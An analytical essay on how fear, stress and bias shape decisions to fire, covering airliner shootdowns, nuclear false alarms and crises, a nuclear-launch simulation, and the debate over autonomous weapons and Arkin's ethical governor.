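Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just left Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at US bases in Iraq, and its forces expected retaliation. Iran took several days to admit responsibility. In the foreword to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, the Canadian prime minister says that Canada's public statement of its intelligence forced the admission.

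According to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), Iran's first detailed report described three failures: human error, a misaligned missile system and firing without authorisation. The unit had mistaken the plane for a US missile. Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, reports that the launcher's bearings were off by 107 degrees. An error that large could make an airliner leaving the airport seem to come from a direction no departing flight would. A calm operator would have seen the same false picture, although he might have been more willing to wait for permission. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the general responsible for the unit, said soon after the shootdown that the operator had ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors.

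Iran's final report, in 2021, found that neither the plane's path nor its altitude had contributed to the mistake, according to the BBC's *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752*. It blamed the failure of measures meant to protect flights from dangers created by the "alertness of defense forces", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*. "Alertness" here could mean orders and readiness as much as fear.

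Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and Ukraine rejected the result. A finding that one unit made a mistake is also convenient for the officials who had left the airspace open to civilian flights that night.

### The Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the US cruiser Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The jets were returning from a strike on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the ship's crew had mistaken the first for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025).

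The carrier group had entered the Red Sea a week before and had launched its first attack hours earlier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis then fired drones and cruise missiles at the group sooner than the crew expected, which put extra stress on people and equipment. The crew therefore had reason to expect a real missile, just as the Vincennes crew had reason to expect a real attack.

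*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) describes the findings of the Navy's investigation as a rapid series of missteps on top of a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's codeword for possible friendly fire.

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors in the shootdown: too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. One officer on the Vincennes spoke up, but not forcefully enough to change anything, and Carlson did not speak up at all. The summary does not mention fear or fatigue, though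 better training and firmer objections might still be what a frightened crew needs most.

### Would a calmer crew have held fire?

The three officers who reviewed the Vincennes case implied different answers to whether a calmer crew would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought relying on the computer's data might have prevented the shot, and Crist thought the false report of a dive may have decided it. On either view, a calmer crew that reported the altitude correctly might have saved the plane. Crowe thought Rogers would have fired at a climbing, unidentified plane as well, so on his view a calmer crew probably would not have saved it. All three had the same evidence, which cannot settle who was right because it cannot show what would have happened with a calmer crew.

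Stress was at most one cause among several, and we can't say exactly what a calmer version of events would have looked like. If we imagine the crew calm because there was no gunfight, we also remove one of their main reasons for expecting an attack. Many other changes might have saved the plane, for example if it had left on time, if the transponder signal had faded before it reached the ship, or if the large screens had shown altitude.

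Including the other shootdowns doesn't solve this problem, because inquiries follow disasters and seldom examine frightened crews who correctly held their fire. To compare stressed and calm crews fairly, researchers would need to present every crew with the same mix of airliners and attackers in simulators like those of the TADMUS programme.

| Case | Emotion or fatigue | Information | Equipment | Time |
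|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Stress "may have played a major role"; Crist also cited fatigue | False reports of a military code and a dive | Radar worked; large screens did not show altitude | About 7 minutes from detection to firing, with less than 1 for the final decision |
| Patriot, 2003 | Not a main finding | No transponder reply from the Tornado; crews lacked a wider picture of the airspace | Software classified aircraft as missiles | About 1 minute for the Tornado |
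| Flight 752, 2020 | "Alertness of defense forces" | Unit took the airliner for a missile and fired without authorisation | Launcher misaligned by 107 degrees | 10 seconds, according to the general responsible |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | None in the Navy's summary | Ship took a returning jet for a missile; weak backup and cohesion | Equipment failures | A rapid series of missteps |

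## How have people judged nuclear alarms and crises?

On several occasions, nuclear warning systems have reported attacks that weren't happening. Each time, people discovered or suspected the mistake within minutes, and nobody launched a weapon. These episodes are the closest thing to a real test of how people judge missile warnings. But many of the best-known details come from accounts witnesses gave years later, some of which conflict.

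### Three false alarms

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A large missile attack, from a new US radar in Greenland | Radar echoes from the rising moon | The Soviet leader was in New York |
| 9 November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack, on screens at US command centres | Data from a test scenario | Satellites and radars had detected no missiles |
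| 26 September 1983 | Five US missiles, from Soviet satellites | Sunlight reflecting off clouds | Too few missiles, and a new system |

The Greenland radar measured distance by timing echoes. Its designers expected it to detect missiles up to about 3,000 miles away, whose echoes return in about three hundredths of a second. Echoes from the moon take about two and a half seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, and the computer matched the moon's echoes to the wrong pulses, which made the moon look like something much closer. At NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, the deputy commander responded to the alarm by asking where Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, an unlikely place for him to be during a Soviet attack on the United States. Accounts differ over how seriously the officers took the alarm.

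In the 1979 alarm, test data reached the warning system's live computers, though it is less clear how. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and the alarm was over in about six minutes. Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, writes that someone had left a training tape in the system and that the world "came within minutes of nuclear war". The malfunction was dangerous, but starting a war would still have taken several more decisions.

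Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, describes in his memoirs a false alarm that reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 220 Soviet missiles had been launched, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. He had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Accounts differ on whether this happened in November 1979 or during another false alarm in June 1980.

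### Stanislav Petrov's reasons and feelings

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when the computer reported one missile from the United States and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very tense. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false before he could be sure.

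In later interviews he gave several reasons. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and the staff who watched its pictures could not see a missile. Ground radar later found nothing either.

The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a malfunction. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1% of real first strikes would begin with so few missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show so few. Seeing five missiles would then cut the odds of an attack, relative to a malfunction, by a factor of 50. The same reasoning would not have helped in 1979, because the test scenario imitated a full-scale attack, so officers needed a second source of data.

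Petrov recalled being unable to move at first and feeling as if he were sitting in a hot frying pan. He also spoke of a gut feeling that the alarm was false, and put the odds at about even. Borger mentions only the gut feeling, but Petrov was an engineer who knew the system well, so his intuition may have reflected that knowledge. If his memory is accurate, he reasoned well while badly frightened, though his reasons may have become tidier over years of retelling.

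Borger writes that Petrov "went against protocols". Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, and he did report. He broke a rule if his instructions required him to report the computer's warning as an attack, as popular versions claim, but not if they left the assessment to him. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log during the alarm.

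We also can't know whether Petrov prevented a war. He kept a false report of an attack from going up the chain of command at a tense time, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would not have launched on satellite data alone.

### What a week changed in the Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, the day Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing them. A secret recording captured Kennedy saying that they would certainly take out the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the idea of a naval blockade the same day. Kennedy had chosen the blockade by 20 October and announced it on 22 October. That December he told television interviewers that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours.

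The week also produced new information and arguments, so the change can't be put down simply to cooler tempers. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and Robert Kennedy compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Advisers also didn't all move in the same direction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb throughout, and *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020) describes how General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, urged President Kennedy to do so. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, moved from doing nothing to favouring an air strike.

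Even after a week of discussion, none of the Americans knew that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

On 27 October a US spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) notes that the fighters sent up in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures required it. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another spy plane without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the responsible missile site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait. Having more time had helped him find a better plan on the first day, and this time he did better by departing from what had been agreed.

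### Anger on submarine B-59

That afternoon US destroyers enforcing the blockade found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow, and the air inside was very hot and high in carbon dioxide.

The famous account comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, who published it about 40 years later. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. The popular version adds the claims that three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo and that only Arkhipov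 refused.

Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order. Arkhipov said in a 1997 talk that the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. US aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on and guns firing, and he thought a dazzled captain could have mistaken this for an attack, dived and used his weapons. On his account, the main danger was a misreading of American signals, which better communication could have prevented even if the captain was furious.

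Witnesses also disagree about the orders. Officially, the captains needed Moscow's permission to fire the torpedo, but some remembered a senior officer telling them before they sailed that they could fire it if the Americans put a hole in their submarine.

If Orlov is right, two officers in the same heat and bad air reacted very differently, and discussion stopped one man's anger from deciding the outcome. That supports involving more than one person in a launch, though a single incident is little evidence of how often the second person would be the calmer one.

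### Nixon's drinking and the 1973 alert

On the night of 24 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send troops to the region. In response, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and a few other senior officials met and raised the alert level of US forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. President Richard Nixon was upstairs in the White House and did not attend.

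Some writers suspect that Nixon was absent on the night of the alert because he was drunk. The best documentary evidence is a transcript of a telephone call on 11 October, almost two weeks earlier, in which Kissinger put off a call from the British prime minister because Nixon had been "loaded" when he and Kissinger last spoke. The transcript is good evidence about Nixon's condition that day, but only weak evidence about the night of the alert. Exhaustion or distress could also explain his absence, since he was in the middle of the Watergate scandal and had just forced out the special prosecutor investigating him. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he had supported an alert.

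Even if Nixon was drunk, the case would show sober officials acting without a president, rather than a drunk president making a nuclear decision. That raises a separate problem about who was in command. A more dramatic story, that Nixon drunkenly ordered a nuclear strike on North Korea in 1969, rests on second-hand recollections. Pauly and McDermott write that Nixon's "serious drinking" probably left him with less self-control than he believed, but they say this in a single sentence that relies on an earlier book by McDermott.

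### Loss of self-control as a source of risk

Pauly and McDermott's larger argument starts from the puzzle of why threats to start a nuclear war ever work when two countries can destroy each other, since a rational leader would never carry them out. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the two sides to mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by dancing about on the loose gravel, where both might slip. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and he thought the chance had to come from something outside the leader's control.

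Pauly and McDermott object that an accident alone does not start a nuclear war. Unless a machine retaliates automatically, someone still has to choose how to respond, as Kennedy did when he lost the spy plane. They argue that the element of chance can come from the leader's own mind. A leader might retaliate out of panic, humiliation or a desire for revenge, even knowing that it would be disastrous, or might misread the enemy's intentions. Subordinates might also act without permission.

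Each side knows that the other's leader might lose control, and may back down for fear of it. So the emotion that makes a crisis dangerous also helps nuclear threats work. On this theory, a leader known to be perfectly rational would find it harder to deter an attack, because an enemy could count on him not to retaliate once retaliation was pointless.

It is hard to pretend convincingly to have lost control. In 1969 Nixon sent 18 bombers carrying nuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace to make North Vietnam think he was too angry to restrain, an approach he called his "madman theory". North Vietnamese officials saw him as calculating and thought his threats were weakening as American troops went home. The flights were also dangerous because two of the bombers flew too close to each other.

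The evidence that real leaders lose control in this way is weaker. Pauly and McDermott take the Soviet ambassador's 1973 remark to Kissinger that Moscow had become "so angry, they want troops" as a sign that policymakers see the value of anger in bargaining. But if anger is useful in bargaining, an ambassador has a reason to exaggerate it. Several of their other examples involve soldiers sacking cities, which is very different from a leader ordering a nuclear launch. Pauly and McDermott also rely on the 2001 finding that anger makes people take more risks and fear makes them more cautious, which later studies have only partly confirmed.

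They write that most leaders control their emotions most of the time, but also that most people can't control strong anger or fear under stress. These claims could both be true, but the danger in a nuclear crisis depends on how often leaders fail to control their emotions, which nobody knows. They do show that leaders' calm behaviour in past crises doesn't guarantee that the next leader will stay calm.

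### Overconfidence in personalist leaders

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, is most worried about personalist leaders, who hold power themselves rather than sharing it with strong institutions. She describes four biases:

| Bias | What it means | McDermott's example or application |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Being surer than one's accuracy justifies | Overconfident players in war games were more likely to attack |
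| Planning fallacy | Underestimating time and costs | Vladimir Putin expected to win in Ukraine in three days |
| Illusion of validity | Trusting a prediction because it fits a neat story | Donald Trump dismissed Chinese drills near Taiwan, citing his good relationship with Xi Jinping |
| Prominence effect | Letting the most easily justified value, usually security, outweigh everything else | Leaders can justify enormous violence as protecting their citizens |

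None of these requires fear or anger, so keeping a leader calm would not remove them. Time pressure can still make them worse by encouraging quick, intuitive decisions.

Everyone has these biases to some degree. McDermott argues that personalist leaders are more vulnerable to them because they choose advisers for loyalty, so fewer people will tell them that they are wrong. Their confidence may also have helped them win power, and so they learn to trust their instincts. Yet nuclear crises are too rare for any leader to get the practice and feedback needed to develop reliable instincts.

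The argument is plausible, but McDermott does not measure whether personalist leaders are more biased than others. Examples such as Ukraine come from plans that failed, and outcome bias makes it easy to see overconfidence in them. Elected leaders can shut out dissent too. When Jimmy Carter was planning the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, he held the decisive meetings while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state who opposed the mission, was away. And because a US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, strong institutions may constrain that decision less than most others.

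In May 2026, during the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to President Trump in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*. They argued that he showed many of the psychological characteristics that might lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. They based this judgement on his public behaviour, and no one can test it without a crisis.

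McDermott recommends that leaders practise with checklists before a crisis. The checklists would require leaders to state their most important values and consider other explanations before authorising a launch. She acknowledges that the leaders who most need such a procedure are the least likely to accept it.

### Why the record can't give a success rate

All the cases available for study ended without nuclear war. If each false alarm had the same chance of starting one, that chance could be as high as 63% and the three alarms in the table would still have a 5% chance of all passing safely. It would take about 300 alarms without a war to lower that upper limit from 63% to 1%.

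Even 300 cases would not settle the question, because a full-scale nuclear war might leave nobody able to study the decision that caused it. Surviving researchers would therefore tend to find a perfect record whether the risk had been high or low. Secrecy distorts the record further, and so does storytelling, which favours the frightened officer who prevents a war over the one who correctly dismisses a routine fault. A 1980 US Senate report recorded more than 3,000 low-level alerts in eighteen months, nearly all of which are now forgotten.

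Because there were no real attacks, researchers also can't use the alarms to estimate anyone's sensitivity or decision threshold. An officer who ignored every warning would have the same perfect record as one who assessed each warning carefully.

### Playing the president

Simulations can produce failures that have not occurred in history. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality exercise called the Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that they recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington and collected data from September to December 2021.

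Borger, a journalist who tried the simulation, began in the Oval Office. A siren sounded and an officer took him to an underground room. Voices told him that Russia had launched 299 missiles, probably at US missile silos, and that about 2 million Americans would die. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic. A clock already showed less than 13 minutes, and a general warned Borger that the United States would lose all its land-based missiles if he didn't decide before it reached zero. Borger then received three options on paper, which would kill 5 to 15 million, 10 to 25 million or 30 to 45 million Russians.

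Most participants launched, though reports differ on how many. Kütt told Borger that most people had picked an "escalatory option" and very few had decided not to respond. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two-thirds. The figures may cover different groups, or count unclear cases differently. Borger, for example, rejected all three options and ordered a strike only if missiles landed and proved the attack real, which could count as launching or as not launching. Other researchers could check the figures against the session and interview transcripts that Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited in *Nuclear Biscuit*.

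Participants told Weiner that they wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thought some picked an option just to get the experience over with. Borger struggled to follow the briefing over the siren, and took several minutes to remember that he was the president and could have it turned off. He froze in the final minutes. Weiner also found that people fell back on familiar official language and concentrated on protecting missiles rather than lives.

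CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), the summary of a talk by Weiner, concludes that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in such a crisis. The deadline gives some support to this conclusion, because US submarines could still retaliate after the silos were destroyed, so losing the silos was a weak reason to hurry. But the launch rate alone can't show how much stress contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison group with the same information and options but plenty of time and no siren. Participants also knew that nobody would die, and some may have launched because doing nothing seemed boring.

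Real presidents have little more practice than these volunteers. According to Borger, the researchers found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in a realistic drill.

The president would also be choosing among plans that other people had written in calmer conditions, and even then those people were not cautious about casualties. Slovic and Lin cite the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who reported that the expected death toll of the US war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. Planners had replaced atomic bombs with far more powerful hydrogen bombs, without deciding that more people needed to die. In 1981 the negotiation expert Roger Fisher proposed implanting the launch code next to a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one person before killing millions. One objection was that this would distort the president's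 judgement.

A simpler change would be to put "don't launch" on the list. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a later survey in which Weiner tested this. More people declined to launch when the list included that choice, and those who switched came from the group that had picked the option with the fewest casualties. Respondents could always refuse, but apparently some had not thought of it. Adding an option to the list also changed some people's choices in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, where respondents had no siren or deadline. Weiner wants every briefing to present not launching as prominently as the strikes.

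## Would a decision-maker without anger or fear behave better in war?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Most of his critics accept that fear and anger lead soldiers to do terrible things, but they object that a machine would also lack things that hold soldiers back, such as mercy or an understanding of what the people in front of them are doing.

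### Arkin's argument

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts with how badly soldiers behave. He cites the Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq along with older accounts of atrocities, and concludes that we can't expect normal people to follow the laws of war in battle, even with training. He doesn't expect robots to be perfect, but argues that fewer civilians would die if robots broke those laws less often than soldiers do.

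His first reason for thinking they might is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching figure is armed may die, but a commander can accept losing a robot. The robot can therefore have a much higher decision threshold. Suppose it has the same sensitivity as the exhausted radar operator in the invented example (d′ of 1.68). If it fired on only 2% of harmless people, rather than that operator's 20%, it would recognise about 36% of attackers rather than 80%. That might be acceptable when a miss would lose only a machine, but not when the robot is guarding a ship or a platoon. A person controlling a robot remotely can also wait, so this is a better argument for keeping soldiers out of danger than for delegating the decision to a machine.

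Arkin's next premise is that engineers can build robots without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, also expected robots to be free of the "emotions, adrenaline, and stress" that lead soldiers to commit war crimes. This is plausible for a robot that follows programmed rules, but less certain for large language models, which learn from human writing and may have internal states that work somewhat like emotions.

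Removing emotion would also leave many causes of war crimes in place. Arkin lists eleven, but only four (revenge, stress, frustration and pleasure in killing) are clearly emotional. Others include unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, and both could affect a robot through the people who program and command it.

Arkin also thinks robots could avoid scenario fulfilment, citing the Vincennes as an example. A computer has no stake in its first assessment, but its designers' assumptions can still cause errors, as when the Patriot's software classified a Tornado as a missile. Arkin adds that robots could carry better sensors, combine more information in less time than humans, and report crimes by the soldiers alongside them.

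These claims are all about what robots could do. In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls his laboratory's work "baby-steps". He expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, and "not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium on using them until they meet international standards.

### How the ethical governor works

With funding from the US Army, Arkin's laboratory designed software to make a robot obey the laws of war. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the software's main part, the ethical governor, which sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. They named it after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe limits.

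The governor first turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, for example that the target is near a medical facility. It then runs through a series of checks:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Would the attack break any prohibition in the laws of war or the rules of engagement? One breach is enough to block it.
3. Do the rules of engagement require an attack on this target? If none does, the robot holds fire.
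4. Is there a combination of weapon, aim and firing position that would probably destroy the target without excessive harm to civilians? If so, the robot uses the best one.

An attack has to pass all four. When the governor blocks one, it tells the operator which rule was the reason.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a computer simulation. In one scenario, a drone ordered to attack groups of enemy soldiers detects some at a funeral, inside a zone where it may fire. The drone's control program proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because a rule forbids attacks near cultural landmarks, which here include cemeteries.

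Arkin and colleagues based the scenario loosely on a real event in 2006, when American officers watched a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and held their fire. The simulation shows that a program can apply the same restraint if it is told that the men are enemy soldiers and the place is a cemetery, but not that a robot could work out either fact. The researchers assumed accurate identification of targets, which they said was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. The governor can therefore make a robot more cautious, but no better at identifying targets.

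A second component keeps a running score that the researchers call guilt. The score rises when an attack kills civilians or does more damage than the robot predicted, and when operators criticise the robot. Each incident adds

guilt = a × (β − θ)

where β is a weighted total of the casualties and excess damage, θ is a minimum that the designers set, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for more important missions. As the score rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. In the researchers' example, a is 0.75. If a commander rated the mission as vital and a fell to 0.25, the same deaths would add only a third as much.

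The researchers say in a footnote that the robot doesn't feel anything. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence, still objects to the word "guilt" in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He compares the score to a thermostat, which also acts when a number passes a limit, and suggests the name "weapons disabler" instead. He worries that words like guilt and compassion will persuade politicians that a robot can reason about right and wrong.

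### Telling civilians from fighters

Sharkey's main objection is that robots can't reliably identify lawful targets. He gives three reasons. Their sensors can detect a human being but not much more. The law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. And robots lack the common sense to make up for the missing definition. Israel's Harpy, a weapon that seeks out and dives onto enemy radars, can't distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

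Even people find the law hard to apply. Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, describes the Red Cross's guidance on when a civilian who joins the fighting becomes a lawful target. The person's act must be likely to cause military harm, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected property. It must cause the harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. A man who fires at intruders to protect his family does not meet the last condition, although his shot may look just like an insurgent's.

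Weighing civilian deaths against military gain raises a similar difficulty. Sharkey separates an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that does the least harm, and software can already help with it. If the target is near a school with 200 children, software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all of them. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth any children's lives, which Sharkey thinks only an accountable commander should do. The governor doesn't solve this problem either, because people tell it how important the target is.

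Arkin replies that a robot doesn't need all of a person's moral abilities to do better than soldiers in a narrow setting. An undersea weapon that hunts submarines, for instance, will encounter few civilians. He also sees no fundamental scientific barrier to doing more.

Part of Sharkey's case is out of date, because modern AI systems learn from examples and nobody has to write a definition of a civilian in code. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic take learning systems into account in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), but still doubt that they could read people's intentions. They argue that a machine can't predict others' emotions because it has none. That seems too strong, since Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models averaged 81% on standard tests of emotional understanding, compared with 56% for people. But those tests used written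 questions, and a weapon would have to interpret people's behaviour from sensor data, such as images of someone running in the dark.

The campaign group's evidence about data is more persuasive. Some armies already use software that finds targets partly from mobile phone signals, which give only a phone's approximate position and can't show who is carrying it. Better reasoning can't make up for such poor information. The group also points out that people may behave differently when they face a machine, and that a robot might mistake their fear for a threat.

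### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Asaro separates whether a machine could make lawful decisions to kill from whether it should make them. He thinks it should not, however accurate it becomes. In his view, the laws of war not only sort people into targets and non-targets but also require someone to consider the loss of human life an attack will cause, just as a fair trial requires a person to hear the evidence.

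Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, took a similar position in a 2013 report. He argued that if letting machines decide whom to kill is wrong in itself, "no other consideration can justify" using them, however competent they are (as summarised by Stop Killer Robots, 2013). He also argued that someone has to make the decision and carry the moral weight of each death. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine denies its victims dignity by reducing them to data points, even if it never makes a mistake.

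One reply to the dignity objection is that it also applies to many accepted weapons. An artillery crew may know only the coordinates of the people it kills, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) notes that other weapons also compromise human dignity and that the concept of dignity is ambiguous. She opposes autonomous weapons but advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

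Arkin would reply that the victims have more to gain from staying alive. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in a battle and robots would kill five, he thinks there may be a moral duty to use the robots. Heyns and Asaro would still refuse to use them. Better evidence about accuracy can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the way someone dies matters apart from how many people die.

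Asaro's standard is also demanding for people. He requires a decision-maker who has enough time, training and information, and who is accountable for the result. Someone who has to approve targets in a rush or under extreme stress may, he writes, be "no better than an automaton". The captain of the Vincennes had only about four minutes, during a gunfight, and relied on false reports, so his decision would hardly have met this standard. Asaro thinks that human failings under pressure are no reason to lower the standard, and he doesn't conclude that a machine may as well take over. He blames the people who design systems that force such hasty decisions. That is a good argument against a targeting office that hurries its analysts, but designers can't control how much time an incoming missile leaves for a decision.

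The dignity objection is weakest in missile defence, where the target is usually another machine. Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that lack meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. At least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty.

### Compassion and reluctance to kill

Human Rights Watch agrees that a robot would not shoot out of fear or anger, but objects that it would also lack compassion, which makes soldiers reluctant to kill. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell no longer saw him as a fascist, but as a fellow human being. The soldier was a lawful target, so an ethical governor enforcing the laws of war would not have blocked the shot.

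Arkin and colleagues answer that lawmakers have already written much compassion into the laws of war, such as in the rules protecting the wounded. A robot that always obeyed those laws, they argue, would treat people as a compassionate soldier is supposed to. This is a fair reply about prisoners and civilians, whom the law protects, but it does not cover mercy like Orwell's, which went further than the law required.

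It is unclear how often soldiers show such mercy. Human Rights Watch quotes a retired US Army Ranger, Dave Grossman, who wrote that most men have "an intense resistance to killing their fellow man". Grossman relied heavily on S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Arkin cites the same figure, but as evidence that soldiers often fail to do their job. Historians have since found little sign that Marshall collected the data systematically, so the figure is weak support for either argument. The surveys in Iraq asked soldiers whether they had mistreated civilians, but not whether they had spared anyone they could lawfully have killed. Without knowing how often both happen, nobody can say whether removing emotion would lead to fewer deaths overall.

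Compassion can also favour one's own side. In the nuclear surveys by Slovic and colleagues, some of the support for bombing a city seems to have come from concern for American troops.

To improve conduct in war, Noel Sharkey would spend money not on robots but on studying where soldiers' moral reasoning fails and training them better. Soldiers reported less mistreatment of civilians after the Army's ethics training in Iraq, which gives his proposal tentative support.

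### Unlawful orders

A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a robot might do whatever its owner tells it. Human Rights Watch warns that abusive governments could use autonomous weapons to suppress dissent. It quotes Asaro's argument that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they seldom carried it out. A dictator normally has to persuade thousands of police officers and soldiers to cooperate, but with enough robots he would need only the people who maintain and program them.

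Engineers could give robots the power to refuse orders. The ethical governor, for example, would block an attack on a cemetery even if a junior officer wanted it. But Arkin acknowledges that armed forces might be reluctant to let robots refuse orders, and Lin and colleagues list the refusal of a legitimate order among the risks of military robots. The design also lets operators override the guilt score's ban on firing if they accept responsibility and an outside review. Most importantly, the governor enforces whatever rules its owners give it, so it might stop a brutal lieutenant but not a government that had removed the rule against shooting protesters.

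Soldiers are an unreliable safeguard too. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of villagers, many of them on an officer's orders. A few soldiers refused to take part, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. Thompson saved lives, but most of the victims were already dead. Robots with a rule against shooting unarmed people might have spared more of the villagers, but if they lacked that rule, there would have been nobody like Thompson among them to intervene.

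The company that supplies the software can also refuse. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". He quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. A supplier's refusal therefore offers little protection if another company will take the contract.

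### Does good judgement need emotion?

Even Arkin and colleagues accept that a truly ethical robot may need emotions "at some level". The best-known scientific argument that good decisions depend on feeling is the somatic marker hypothesis. The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed it in the 1990s to explain the behaviour of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. One patient, whom he called Elliot, kept his intelligence and memory after surgeons removed a brain tumour, but made ruinous choices about work and money. He could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and he described his misfortunes with almost no feeling.

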